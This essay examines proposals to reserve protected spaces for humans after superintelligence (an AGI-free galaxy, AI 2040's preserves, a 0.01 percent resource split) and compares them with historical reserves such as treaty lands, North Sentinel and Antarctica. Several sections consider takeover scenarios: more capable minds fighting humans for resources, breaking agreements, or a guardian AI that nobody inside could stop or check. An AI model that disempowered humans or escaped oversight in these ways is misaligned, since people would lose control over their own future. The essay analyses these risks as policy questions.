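The largest proposed reserve comes from kh, a user of the forum LessWrong. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, kh asks anyone who lets an AI improve itself to make sure that every living person can move to a galaxy without AGI (AI with general intelligence like a human's). The settlers would wake up on a planet as similar as possible to Earth before AGI. Nothing outside the galaxy could affect them, and they probably couldn't see beyond it. This could be done by choosing a galaxy so remote that the expansion of the universe hides every other civilisation from it, and keeping the settlers frozen until it was ready.

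An AI could talk people into staying, so kh would ideally have each person's pre-AGI self choose whether to go. Anyone who couldn't decide might split into two copies, one to go and one to stay. The ban on AGI could be permanent, or last 100 or 1,000 years to give the settlers time to think. A shorter ban would also be easier to write, because nobody can yet say how many artificial parts a brain may have under the ban. AI might be allowed to prevent unwanted deaths or supply better textbooks, though kh finds even these changes frightening if they come too fast.

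kh puts the chance of an outcome this good at below 1 percent and means the proposal partly as a test. Someone who would trust an AI to rule for ever should be able to explain how it would keep one galaxy safe for humans for trillions of years. A commenter who liked the idea of a buffer against AI worried that humanity would split into a million or a billion galaxies, each with its preferred amount of AI, and lose its unity.

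The most recent proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes its description of the world in 2036, which has three kinds of territory. Industrial zones contain strip mines and city-sized factories with robots but no people. *Arcologies* are tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. Everything else, 99 percent of the world, is a historic or nature preserve. Paris, New York and Yosemite have more tourists but look much as they did in 2025.

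These zones exist largely for security. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains that uneven growth could start an arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise ninefold in ten years. Someone might also use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon. Governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to places that all of them can inspect. People everywhere can still use AI as capable as the best human experts, so the preserves protect places from industry more than they protect people from other minds.

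| Proposal | Size | Who may enter or leave | Technology inside | Duration | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | The Earth | Anyone who becomes far more capable has to leave | Robots that serve humans | No fixed term | The Earth's own robots |
| Tegmark's human-only zones | Part of the Earth | Humans may leave; enhanced people and advanced AI stay out | Machines below human-level general intelligence | As long as machines respect property | Property law |
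| *Sanctuary for Humans* | The Earth or the solar system | All living humans may stay; other minds stay out | Open | For ever | Open |
| kh | One galaxy, perhaps more | Any living human may enter; no contact with outside | No AGI; perhaps very slow enhancement | For ever, or 100 to 1,000 years | AI that only enforces the ban |
| *AI 2040* preserves | 99 percent of the world | Residents and tourists | AI, but no AI-driven industrial boom | Open | Governments that inspect one another's zones |

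### Who would look after 99 percent of the world?

About 18 percent of the world is protected for nature today, and governments are struggling to reach 30 percent by 2030. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* asks who would protect 99 percent within a decade, and why.

People might drift into the arcologies because jobs had disappeared elsewhere and their dividends bought more there. In the places they left, roofs would fall in, footpaths would disappear, and wildlife that depends on management would change. Small budgets and volunteers now do much of the upkeep that prevents this.

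Governments might instead plan which land to protect, but they would then have to decide whose neighbourhood becomes a factory and what to do about residents who refuse to sell. If they left it to the market, the richest communities would probably get the protection and the power to decide which version of local history to preserve.

Some commenters thought this made the problem sound harder than it is. Zoning rules already prevent most new building in many cities, so those cities would count as preserves if the rules stayed in force. One commenter expected early superintelligence to need at most 1 percent of the planet's surface, and probably ten to ten thousand times less. One percent of the land alone is about 1.5 million square kilometres, a little less than the area of Mongolia.

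The reply about zoning works for Paris, where residents already mend their own roofs, but not for a town that empties out. There should be enough money to maintain such a town, because the scenario's dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But only local people have much of the knowledge needed to look after an old building or a meadow, and they may not want to share it with outsiders or their machines.

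The lack of a stated purpose is a bigger gap, because nobody can tell whether a preserve has succeeded without knowing what it is for. The purpose also affects what a preserve needs. A village for tourists needs hotels and roads, a refuge for wildlife needs fewer people, and a village whose residents want to carry on as they are may need none of these.

Zoning is also hard to reconcile with the arcologies, because their builders choose sites where planning rules won't stop them. The preserves depend on governments continuing to enforce limits on where industry may go. If artificial workers multiplied without those limits, rents could rise hundreds of times over, as in the earlier example of falling wages, and many residents would sell.

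### Would a guaranteed refuge help people think?

*Sanctuary for Humans* defends its reserve with an argument about judgement. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. If people manage to make AI safe, humans will probably decide what fills the rest of the universe.
2. The best choice might be a universe of biological humans, or it might be something much stranger, such as a universe of digital minds.
3. People who expect to die or be altered under the stranger option will find reasons to reject it, even if it is better.
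4. If everyone alive has a permanent refuge, nobody has to die under either option.
5. People would then choose more wisely, and a wiser choice about the whole universe is worth far more than one planet or star system.

The arithmetic in the last step is sound. The solar system has about one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight that anything from here could reach, so even a minute improvement in the choice would outweigh the loss from setting the solar system aside. It is much less certain that a refuge would improve the choice at all.

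Some institutions already use protection in this way. Federal judges in the United States hold office for life, and Congress may not cut their pay, so they can rule against the government without fearing for their jobs. This probably makes them more independent, but they still have political loyalties. A refuge would likewise remove only one source of bias.

People would also have to trust that the refuge would last. A woman who sees a 10 percent chance that the guardian will fail in her lifetime still has a strong personal reason to vote for a universe full of people like her. Reassuring her would require a refuge that no one could cancel, set up before the debate began. But the frightened people whose judgement the refuge is supposed to improve would have to build it themselves.

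The argument works best for someone whose only worry is her own death. A father who wants his grandchildren to have children needs a refuge that takes in people not yet born. Someone who cares about human self-rule won't be reassured just because the guardian promises to keep her alive. And many people want a human future out of loyalty or attachment, and would still want it if they were perfectly safe. A refuge gives these people some of what they want too, since it keeps humanity going, but it doesn't correct a mistake on their part.

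A guaranteed home could even make people's judgement worse, because they might think less carefully about whether the minds filling other galaxies would be happy, miserable or incapable of feeling anything. Company directors who have secured their own pensions may similarly vote too readily to close a factory. If digital minds also had a vote, they would fear deletion, and a refuge for humans would not reduce that fear.

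Another concern in the essay is that the people with the most influence might be eager for a future without humans "for no good reason", which makes everyone else unwilling to discuss it. These influential people may not be afraid, in which case a refuge wouldn't change their minds, but it would limit the damage if they got their way. This is a better argument for a refuge than the one about judgement, because it doesn't depend on a theory about how fear affects reasoning.

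### Is one star system enough?

One star system is plenty by present standards. If today's population shared the Sun's output equally, each person would have almost seven trillion times as much power as the average North American uses now. On Earth alone, waste heat would limit eight billion people to about 35 times the current North American average per person.

Others think leaving humans one star would be a catastrophe, even if everyone on its planets were content. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* applies this idea to humanity's share of the future, arguing that humans who keep a few stars out of billions of galaxies lose the chance to grow into the equals of the minds that have the rest.

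It's unclear who would suffer this loss. People who never exist can't miss the galaxies they would have lived in. Living people could lose something if they might otherwise have lived for millions of years and wanted room to change. But nobody owns those galaxies now, and failing to receive something is usually less serious than having it taken away. On Bostrom's definition, machines from Earth that used the galaxies well would fulfil much of the potential, but on the essay's view humans would still have lost that potential.

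Much of the dispute is about how quickly extra resources become less useful. If the aim is as many happy lives as possible, twice the resources are worth twice as much. If the aim is a comfortable life for everyone now alive, almost everything beyond the Earth is surplus. An intermediate view, which economists often take about money, is that each doubling is worth the same amount. Humanity now uses about 19 trillion watts, and reaching the power of all the reachable starlight would take about 110 doublings. The table applies this doubling rule to different reserves, using Ord's figures for starlight.

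| What humans keep | Share of reachable starlight | Share of the possible gain, if each doubling counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, up to its heat limit | 5 × 10⁻³² | 6 percent |
| The solar system | 10⁻²⁰ | 40 percent |
| The Milky Way | 10⁻⁹ | 73 percent |
| 0.01 percent of everything | 10⁻⁴ | 88 percent |
| Everything | 1 | 100 percent |

Under this rule, humans limited to a single star system would lose more than half of what they could have gained, but far from all of it. Going from having the Earth to having the solar system would help them somewhat more than going from having the Milky Way to having everything. The rule is only an assumption, and nobody has experience of the larger amounts. Still, anyone who says that a single star system is ample, or almost nothing, is relying on some rule of this kind.

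### Dividing resources with super-beneficiaries

A third group thinks even one star system is too much to reserve for humans. If the energy that supports one human could support 120 digital minds, a total utilitarian would say that reserving it for humans wastes more than 99 percent of the good it could do.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a way for the two sides to agree. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. To a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. To ordinary humans, it may be more than 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because the total would be so large that 0.01 percent of it would still make them extremely rich. If each doubling of wealth is equally valuable to humans,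 the figure is 88 percent, close to their guess.

A share of 0.01 percent would give humans far more than a sanctuary would. By Ord's count, that share of the reachable universe is two million galaxies. Even if only the Sun were available, 0.01 percent of its output would be over 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

On a strict utilitarian's premises, humans would still be wasting two million galaxies, but handing them over would raise total welfare by less than 0.01 percent. Shulman and Bostrom favour making a split more likely because people may be wrong about ethics, many moral views deserve some weight, and a fight for everything could go badly for either side.

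To make the last reason more exact, suppose the two sides would otherwise fight for everything and humans would win with probability *p*. If the split is worth 90 percent of everything to humans, they should accept it whenever *p* is below 90 percent. The split would guarantee super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent, so they should accept it whenever *p* is above 0.01 percent. Between those limits, both sides prefer the split to a fight, even before counting the damage a war would do.

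If humans had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, purely selfish super-beneficiaries would rather fight than give up 0.01 percent, but they might still offer the solar system. If the solar system were worth 40 percent of humans' possible gain, humans should accept it when their chance of winning is below 40 percent. The other side would lose so little that it should make the offer even if humans had only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of winning. A small reserve is therefore more realistic than a large one as a demand from a weak humanity. Humans could ask for much more if they negotiated while they still had some power, provided the other side kept its word later.

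### A share for each person

People could each receive a share of the universe and decide for themselves what to do with it, instead of all sharing one reserved place. kh estimates that there are around ten reachable galaxies for each person alive, so one galaxy for everyone who wants to avoid AGI is a modest request. Ord's count gives about 2.4 galaxies per person, and Armstrong and Sandberg's gives about half a galaxy.

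kh would count it as a massive failure if each living person didn't get at least a thousandth of an equal share. Together these minimum shares would take up 0.1 percent of everything, ten times what humans get in Shulman and Bostrom's split. kh thinks 100 people could then pool their shares and have a galaxy to themselves. That follows if there are ten galaxies per person, but Ord's count would require about 400 people and Armstrong and Sandberg's about 2,000. The idea survives the correction, since even 2,000 people are a small town.

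The epilogue of *AI 2040* covers how galaxies are divided. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the team put the subject there because it feared that galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* explains that in the epilogue, many people receive claims to galaxies and can trade them for property on Earth. Some people end up with many galaxies, and the rest form a permanent underclass, though a rich one by 2026 standards.

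The critic thinks the usual defence of inequality, that a second mansion adds little to anyone's life, fails here because energy could extend life. A person with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as a person with one. That is a real difference from ordinary luxury, but even an equal share of the Sun's remaining light, if someone could store it without loss, would cover a North American's energy use for about 3 × 10²² years, more than two trillion times the present age of the universe. Dying then, instead of a thousand times later, hardly seems the same kind of injustice as dying at forty for lack of medicine.

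The critic's comparison with post-Soviet Russia is more worrying. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts this would happen with galaxies, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people. That depends on how badly people need the money. Buyers with $16 trillion could offer eight billion people $2,000 each, which would tempt many of today's poor. Someone receiving a dividend of $1.6 million a year would probably ignore the offer, although by then the buyers would be richer too.

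To prevent a sell-off, the critic would ban people from selling their shares, borrowing against them or leasing them for a thousand years. Similar bans already exist, since many countries forbid selling organs and nobody may sell themselves into slavery. The critic also suggests dividing up only the space within 1,000 light years now, and leaving each shell of space beyond that for a later competition or vote. The first region holds very roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people, so nearly all of space would remain unallocated. This would let later generations correct mistakes and give people less reason to grab wealth before AI arrives. A commenter pointed out that people might copy themselves to win the later rounds. The critic would count all the copies as one person, but would still have to decide when a copy has changed enough to count separately.

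Another difficulty is that people might misuse their shares. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* imagines that 95 percent of people strongly oppose something, such as torturing copies of a hated politician, but 0.1 percent want it. With equal shares, that 0.1 percent would control about 20 million galaxies, by Ord's count, and could do it there. The same commenter doubts that most people could manage a galaxy sensibly. Another commenter replies that people could start with a say over their share and gain full control as they became wiser, and that there would be plenty of time for that.

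General laws could rule out the worst uses. The laws in the *AI 2040* epilogue ban slavery and torture, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a guardian AI on every spacecraft to enforce a short list of such rules. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* was still unhappy about giving large parts of the universe to religious or secular fanatics. Another replied that mutual tolerance has worked better than religious war, and expected settlers' beliefs to change within a few thousand years. History supports that expectation for settlers without AI, but a third participant pointed out that believers could order an obedient AI to keep them faithful, and that their neighbours might copy them to prove their own loyalty.

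All these schemes assume that ownership will mean something. *On owning galaxies* dismisses the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies, and blames it on a lack of imagination. A reply accepts that property rights might disappear, but argues that they could survive if AI faithfully followed its makers' written instructions and those instructions didn't include redistributing all wealth. The chance that they survive is enough reason to think about fair shares, but not enough for anyone to rely on owning a galaxy.

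### Keeping the Sun

Anyone who reserves the solar system for humans also has to decide what happens to the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* argues for using its mass as raw material. Over its remaining five billion years, the Sun will turn only about 0.03 percent of its mass into light. A mind that could use all of the Sun's mass for computing would have a few thousand times more energy than one that only collected sunlight.

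This makes the solar system more valuable in absolute terms than a comparison of starlight suggests. But the solar system's share of the whole hardly changes, because other stars also have most of their energy in their mass. The Sun's advantage is that it is close, which would matter to someone with an urgent use for it but very little to a civilisation spreading across galaxies.

If the Sun were removed, lamps in orbit could in principle give the Earth the same light and keep people from freezing, using less than a billionth of the Sun's present output. People who value the Sun only for warmth and daylight might accept the lamps, especially if they received something in return. Others would want the star that humans have always lived under, much as people want their own wedding ring rather than an exact duplicate. Moving the Sun's mass would also disturb the Earth's orbit, so lamps alone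 wouldn't be enough.

People do not yet agree on a fair way to decide whether to reserve the Sun. A majority vote could take it from people who love it, while requiring unanimity would let one person keep it from everyone else. A partial reserve would avoid some of this conflict. Other minds could leave the star intact and collect the light that misses the Earth, which is nearly all of it, but they would get none of the Sun's mass.

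Waiting would also help, because taking a star apart can't be undone. The Sun radiates away less than a ten-billionth of its mass in a thousand years, so almost all of it would still be there if people later decided to use it.

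## How have reserves for weaker peoples and other species fared?

All these proposals depend on a stronger party leaving a weaker one alone for a very long time. Governments have often promised to leave smaller peoples and wildlife alone, and both supporters and critics of a protected human space can find precedents in the results. Rival powers have shared Antarctica peacefully for 65 years, but Native American reservations lost about two-thirds of their land in less than 50 years.

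### Treaty lands

The United States made more than 350 treaties with Native American tribes before it ended the practice in 1871. Typically, a tribe gave up most of its territory and received a guarantee that it could keep the rest as a reservation. Tribes still held 138 million acres in 1887, but only 48 million by 1934. Estimates vary slightly. *Indian Reservations* starts from 136 million acres, and Perlego's *Dawes Act* puts the loss at 86 million acres instead of 90 million.

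Most of this loss was legal under American law. Congress began with the General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) of 1887, which broke up land that tribes had held in common into plots of 40 to 160 acres for individuals and families. The government treated much of what remained as "surplus" and opened it to outsiders. About two-thirds of the total loss, 60 million acres, was land that tribes ceded or the government sold as surplus, according to Our Land, Our Stories, a Rutgers University website.

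At first the government gave the new plots some protection by holding the title in trust for 25 years, during which a family could use its land but couldn't sell or lease it without permission. After that, the family became full owners and could sell to anyone, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. In 1906 the Burke Act let officials end the trust early by declaring an owner "competent", and they did this to some people who had not asked for it. Project 1492 notes that full ownership also made the land taxable, so a family with little cash could lose its farm over unpaid taxes.

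Farming rarely brought in that cash. According to *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*, most of the plots were unsuitable for crops, and the government often spent no more than $10 per person a year on equipment. If officials judged that land was underused, they also forced its owners to lease it out.

Many who voted for the law that gave Native Americans individual plots of land wanted to protect them from losing more land, while others wanted to speed up the loss. The law banned the sale of plots for 25 years, but the ban failed to protect many owners because the government could shorten it. The idea of giving everyone a share of the universe and banning sales for a thousand years is similar.

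Tribes couldn't rely on the courts to stop this. An 1867 treaty said the Kiowa and their neighbours would give up no more land unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. Congress divided their reservation without enough valid signatures. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress had the power to override the treaty.

Congress ended allotment in 1934. Since then, court rulings have restored more money and legal authority than land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the hills back.

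In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation, which covers about three million acres, including most of Tulsa. State courts applied the same reasoning to neighbouring tribes, and recognised reservations now cover more than 40 percent of Oklahoma. This moved many criminal cases to federal and tribal courts, but private owners kept their land. In 2022 the Court restored some of the state's power to prosecute.

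Tribes have recovered land mainly by buying it or through acts of Congress. Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* says the federal government now holds 66 million acres in trust for tribes and individuals, though the usual official figure for surface land is about 56 million. Either way, the long decline has stopped. But on the 75 reservations in a 2017 farm census, non-Native people received 87 percent of farm revenue, so keeping title to land doesn't guarantee most of the income from it.

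### An island closed to visitors

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is home to one of the most isolated peoples in the world. India's official 2011 census estimate, quoted by Vajiram IAS, was 50 people, but nobody has made a proper count. The Sentinelese usually meet strangers with arrows. They also have little or no immunity to common diseases, which is a good reason to leave them alone. The Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, numbered several thousand when Britain set up a penal colony there in 1858, and only about fifty are left.

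The legal protection dates from *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*, published in The Andaman and Nicobar Gazette. It allows the islands' chief commissioner to declare a reserve and ban outsiders from entering without a pass. A notice from April 1957 reserved North Sentinel up to its coastline. According to TNPSC Thervupettagam's *Measures for the protection of Sentinelese tribe*, the reserve now also includes 5 km (about three miles) of sea.

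Trespassing originally carried up to a year in prison. The new penalties are three years for encroaching on a reserve or filming the tribes, and seven for bringing them alcohol or explosives, according to a minister's answer in *Buffer Zone* (2012), a record from the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament.

India's navy, coast guard and police patrol the surrounding waters. They would have reason to do so even without the Sentinelese, because India wants to defend the whole archipelago and stop poaching. IANS's *'Op Falcon' concludes in Andamans with 12 poachers held by ANC* (2026) reports that the three forces worked with the army and air force to catch 12 foreign poachers after a 200-hour jungle search on North Andaman, another island in the chain.

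People still get through. In 2006 the Sentinelese killed two fishermen whose boat had apparently drifted too close. In 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there at night.

Mykhailo Polyakov, a YouTuber from Arizona, made the most recent landing that Indian police have confirmed. After failed attempts in October 2024 and January 2025, he reached the island in an inflatable boat on 29 March 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?*, he blew a whistle for an hour, went ashore for about five minutes, and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. A fisherman saw him returning, and police arrested him two days later. He could have gone to prison for five years but was fined 15,000 rupees, about $161. In May 2026 he posted a video of the trip.

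The patrols therefore failed to stop a man who had already tried twice. His visit might have been disastrous if he had carried an infection ashore. The small fine is unlikely to deter someone who hopes to earn money from a video. Still, no outsider has settled on the island or taken it over, and the Sentinelese still live there without asking India's permission for anything.

Their neighbours show how much this protection depends on what outsiders want. The 1957 notice also reserved Great Nicobar, where the Indian government now plans a container port, an airport and a new town. A commissioner can redraw a reserve's limits, or give unoccupied land to outsiders if he thinks this is in the public interest. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), the researcher Manish Chandi warns that large developments, illegal fishing and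 misguided welfare policies threaten the islands' tribes. North Sentinel has no natural harbour and no known minerals, so the law has not been tested there against a project like the port.

### Parks and their boundaries

Governments have promised far more land to wildlife than to isolated peoples. The official database, Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*, listed 18.45 percent of land and inland waters as protected or conserved in August 2026, or 17.36 percent counting only formal protected areas. By October the total was 18.7 percent, according to UA.News' *COP17 in Yerevan*. The true figure could be higher. A study in *Nature*, described in Veja's *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras* (2026), estimates 26.8 percent, partly because it includes places that governments have not yet recognised as conserved. It extrapolates from countries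 and territories with about a tenth of the world's land.

Governments also weaken or remove protection. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019) searched legal archives and combined the results with existing records. They found 3,749 such cases in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments allowed more human activity in a protected area in 2,705 cases, shrank the area in 698 and abolished it in 346.

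These decisions removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, nearly as much land as Native American tribes held in 1887, and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. Those areas equal about 2 percent and 7 percent, respectively, of the roughly 25 million square kilometres of land now protected. This is a much better record than that of the reservations, though the study probably undercounts the losses because many countries' legal documents are hard to obtain. It also counts only changes in law, so it misses illegal logging in parks that are still legally protected.

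Of the cases with a known cause, 62 percent involved large-scale industry, such as mining, dams, logging or commercial farming. In the tropics, large protected areas close to towns were more likely to lose protection. Governments seem to find it easier to protect places that few people want. In the *Nature* study's sample, polar and alpine regions had the highest coverage.

Protection can also fail after a long series of successes. Golden Kroner and colleagues count 114 failed attempts over thirty years to allow oil and gas development in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge before Congress approved it in 2017. Opponents could keep drilling out only by defeating every attempt.

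Governments sometimes restore protections they have removed. In 2017 President Trump cut the Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by 85 percent, and President Biden restored it in 2021. Golden Kroner and colleagues find that governments later reversed 24 percent of the cuts to protection they studied. But restoring protection can't bring back an old forest that loggers have cut down. Congress removed 30 percent of the land in Yosemite National Park from the park in 1905, and the forests on that land are more fragmented today than those that stayed protected.

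Fewer restrictions can also be fairer. Of the 269 cases in the United States, 186 came from a single 2016 rule that lets tribes gather plants in national parks for traditional uses. Parks have often displaced the people who already lived there, so a reserve can protect one weak party at the expense of another. In Liberia, two organisations want to postpone a planned national park until nearby communities can formalise their rights to the land, according to UA.News. One alternative is to recognise Indigenous peoples' territories as conserved land, though this requires their consent and respect for the way they govern themselves, according to Mongabay's *Glimmers of promise for 30x30 goal* (2024).

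### A continent shared by rivals

Antarctica had no native population to displace, but seven countries claimed parts of it, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own.

Twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Any country with a vote may inspect any other country's station at any time. The treaty neither accepts nor rejects earlier territorial claims, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken them. A 1991 agreement added a ban on mining.

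The Antarctic Treaty came into force in June 1961. It covers everything south of 60 degrees south, about 7 percent of the Earth's surface, and now has 58 parties, half of them with a vote, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). It has probably lasted partly because each side in the Cold War cared more about keeping the other's missiles out than about putting its own in. It probably also helped that no country had to give up its territorial claim, that inspectors could check compliance, and that mining under ice often more than a kilometre thick would have lost money even without a ban.

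Decisions under the Antarctic Treaty require unanimity, which makes the rules hard to weaken but also hard to improve. According to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*, an overwhelming majority at the 2026 meeting supported special protection for emperor penguins, but China and Russia blocked it. The Straits Times reports that almost 120,000 tourists visited Antarctica in 2024–2025, and that the rules for them are still largely voluntary.

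The sea around Antarctica has fared worse than the ice. Countries can sell what they catch there, and they have found it much harder to share. Whalers killed more than a million whales in the Southern Ocean during the twentieth century. Countries now catch krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. A separate commission manages this fishing and also needs unanimity. In October 2026 it failed for the tenth year running to agree on a new marine reserve (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) describes growing pressure to catch more krill.

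The ban on mining in Antarctica may be harder to keep from 2048, when any country with a vote can call a conference to review it. Lifting it would still take broad agreement and new rules on mining, but by then better machines or scarcer metals could have made the minerals there worth digging up.

### What the lasting reserves have in common

Three conditions might explain which reserves lasted: outsiders had little use for the land, someone outside had a motive to enforce the boundary, and those inside had legal standing. The table compares the cases.

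| Reserve | Value to outsiders | Outside enforcer's motive | Legal standing of those inside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American reservations, 1887–1934 | High | Weak, since many voters wanted the land | Treaties that Congress could override | About two-thirds lost |
| Native American reservations since 1934 | Mixed | Stronger, through federal trust duties and courts | Tribes can sue, and members can vote | Losses stopped, with some recovery |
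| North Sentinel | Low | Protecting the tribe and India's own waters | Rights on paper that nobody inside can use | Intact, with brief intrusions |
| Parks and other protected areas | Varies | Often mixed with an interest in development | Usually none for wildlife itself | About 2 percent removed, more weakened |
| Antarctic land | Low so far | Strong, since each power restrains the others | No permanent inhabitants | No mines or wars |

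Low value to outsiders is the best-supported explanation for why reserves survive. It fits North Sentinel and the Antarctic ice, and it helps explain why the Sioux lost the Black Hills soon after prospectors found gold. But low value is unreliable protection, because a discovery or a new machine can quickly make land more valuable. The survival of a reserve that nobody wants is also weak evidence that its guardian would keep a promise when doing so meant giving up something it wanted.

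The motive of whoever enforces a reserve matters most when the land is worth taking. The United States was supposed to hold land in trust for Native Americans, but it also answered to settlers who wanted to farm it, and most Native Americans couldn't vote. Antarctica is safer because a country that broke the rules would alarm all the others. India would gain little by opening North Sentinel and would attract criticism around the world if the Sentinelese died.

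Legal standing can't be essential, because two of the lasting cases lack it, but it has helped people recover some of what they lost. The Creeks had to wait more than a century, but they survived to bring their claim and had a treaty that their lawyers could argue from. Wildlife depends entirely on people willing to sue on its behalf.

These are only a few cases, and the explanations overlap. A government is more likely to respect a people's rights when it doesn't want their land, so the effect of the rights is hard to separate from the effect of the land's low value.

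### Where the comparison fails

A human reserve could be far safer than the treaty lands were, because far more capable minds might not want it. In 1887, reservations covered about 7 percent of what are now the lower 48 states, while the Earth receives a share of the Sun's light about 160 million times smaller than that. But a settler who wanted a farm in Dakota wouldn't have accepted land in Nevada instead. Some minds might likewise want the Earth in particular, to use its factories during their own early growth or for reasons that humans can't guess.

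Far more capable minds might also be better at keeping promises. Most of the members of Congress who divided the reservations took office after their predecessors had made the treaties, and they had to win elections. A mind that could keep its own goals from changing might honour an agreement for as long as the mind existed. It could also guard a boundary better than patrol boats can, and would be unlikely to miss a man in a dinghy. However, better enforcement would not have saved most of the land that tribes lost after 1887, because Congress had changed the law to permit the transfers. A guardian that scrupulously followed a badly written agreement could let humans lose their protected spaces in the same way.

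Other differences are less encouraging. The Antarctic Treaty depends on powers that can punish one another, and Native Americans eventually found allies among other citizens and judges. As with Liechtenstein, such protection would fail if one mind dominated. Several rival minds would protect a human reserve only if at least one cared about it or feared what another would do with it.

The weaker peoples in these cases could also learn the stronger side's language, study its law and argue before its judges. Unlike penguins, humans could plead their case to far more capable minds, but they might never win an argument that those minds wanted to win.

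The record is also very short. Antarctica's 65 years of peace under its treaty are impressive for a treaty, but they are consistent with a wide range of yearly risks of collapse. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the treaty would have had a 52 percent chance of lasting this long, but it would almost certainly collapse within a thousand years.

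## Who would guard the boundary, and would the people inside govern themselves?

A protected human space needs a guardian to keep far more capable minds out and to stop the people inside from building their own. Human patrols could hardly manage the first job, and they might not manage the second for long. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, kh's proposal for a galaxy without AGI, says the AI enforcing the ban would plausibly have to stay more capable than the humans there forever. Nobody inside could then stop that AI if it began to do something other than guard them.

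Past reserves had human guardians, and other humans could at least argue with them, sue them or vote them out. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government take such checks for granted because rulers and the people they rule have always had roughly comparable minds. For example, legislators can read a central bank's minutes, question its governor and choose a different governor next time, so if one check is weak, another may still work. If an authority were far more capable than the legislators, all these checks would weaken together, because each depends on legislators being able to tell whether the authority is doing its job well.

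Rost assumes that the authority is at least trying to carry out its task, so the difficulty would remain even if engineers knew how to give AI good goals.

### Free by permission

In political philosophy, *republicanism* is the view that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. Republicans call being subject to such power *domination*. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit explains domination by extending an image from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Suppose every door is open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them whenever he liked. Anyone who walks through does so only because he allows it. Roman republicans likewise thought that slaves with a kind master were still slaves, even if they could do much as they pleased. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and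 adds that the stronger party doesn't have to account for what it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives an example that is closer to a protected human space. An empire gives the people of its colony no political rights but mostly leaves them alone. The colonists rebel, win independence and set up a government that passes more laws than the empire ever did. If freedom means being left alone, they are now less free, which many people find hard to believe. Humans whose guardian never interfered with their parliaments would be like the colonists before the rebellion.

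Some critics think domination is just the risk of interference. They would call the people inside almost perfectly free if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that the guardian would ever meddle. Republicans reply that a very kind master is still a master, and that the remedy is to reduce his power rather than improve his character.

The critics are right about much of daily life, since a woman deciding whether to start a newspaper mainly needs to know whether anyone will close it. But the republicans have the better answer about human sovereignty. If the guardian can overrule any law and chooses not to, people make their laws with its permission, so they are not sovereign.

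### A master or a law of nature?

The people inside might still govern themselves if their guardian could only enforce one fixed limit. Gravity limits what any parliament can do, but parliaments still make their own laws. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses this comparison to argue that weaker minds could still make their own decisions in a world arranged by a superintelligence, just as "physics doesn't coerce human will".

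*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that a woman's decision is still hers if a superintelligence predicts it or carries it out for her, but not if the superintelligence has rewritten her mind. To tell the difference, the essay suggests considering all the ways her life could have gone, including those with no superintelligence or skilled swindler, and asking what she would have decided in the ones where nobody tampered with her. A commenter objects that people might lose their independence less dramatically, by deferring to the AI until they no longer had the skills to decide for themselves. This is a serious worry about a helpful AI, but less so about a guardian that never gives advice.

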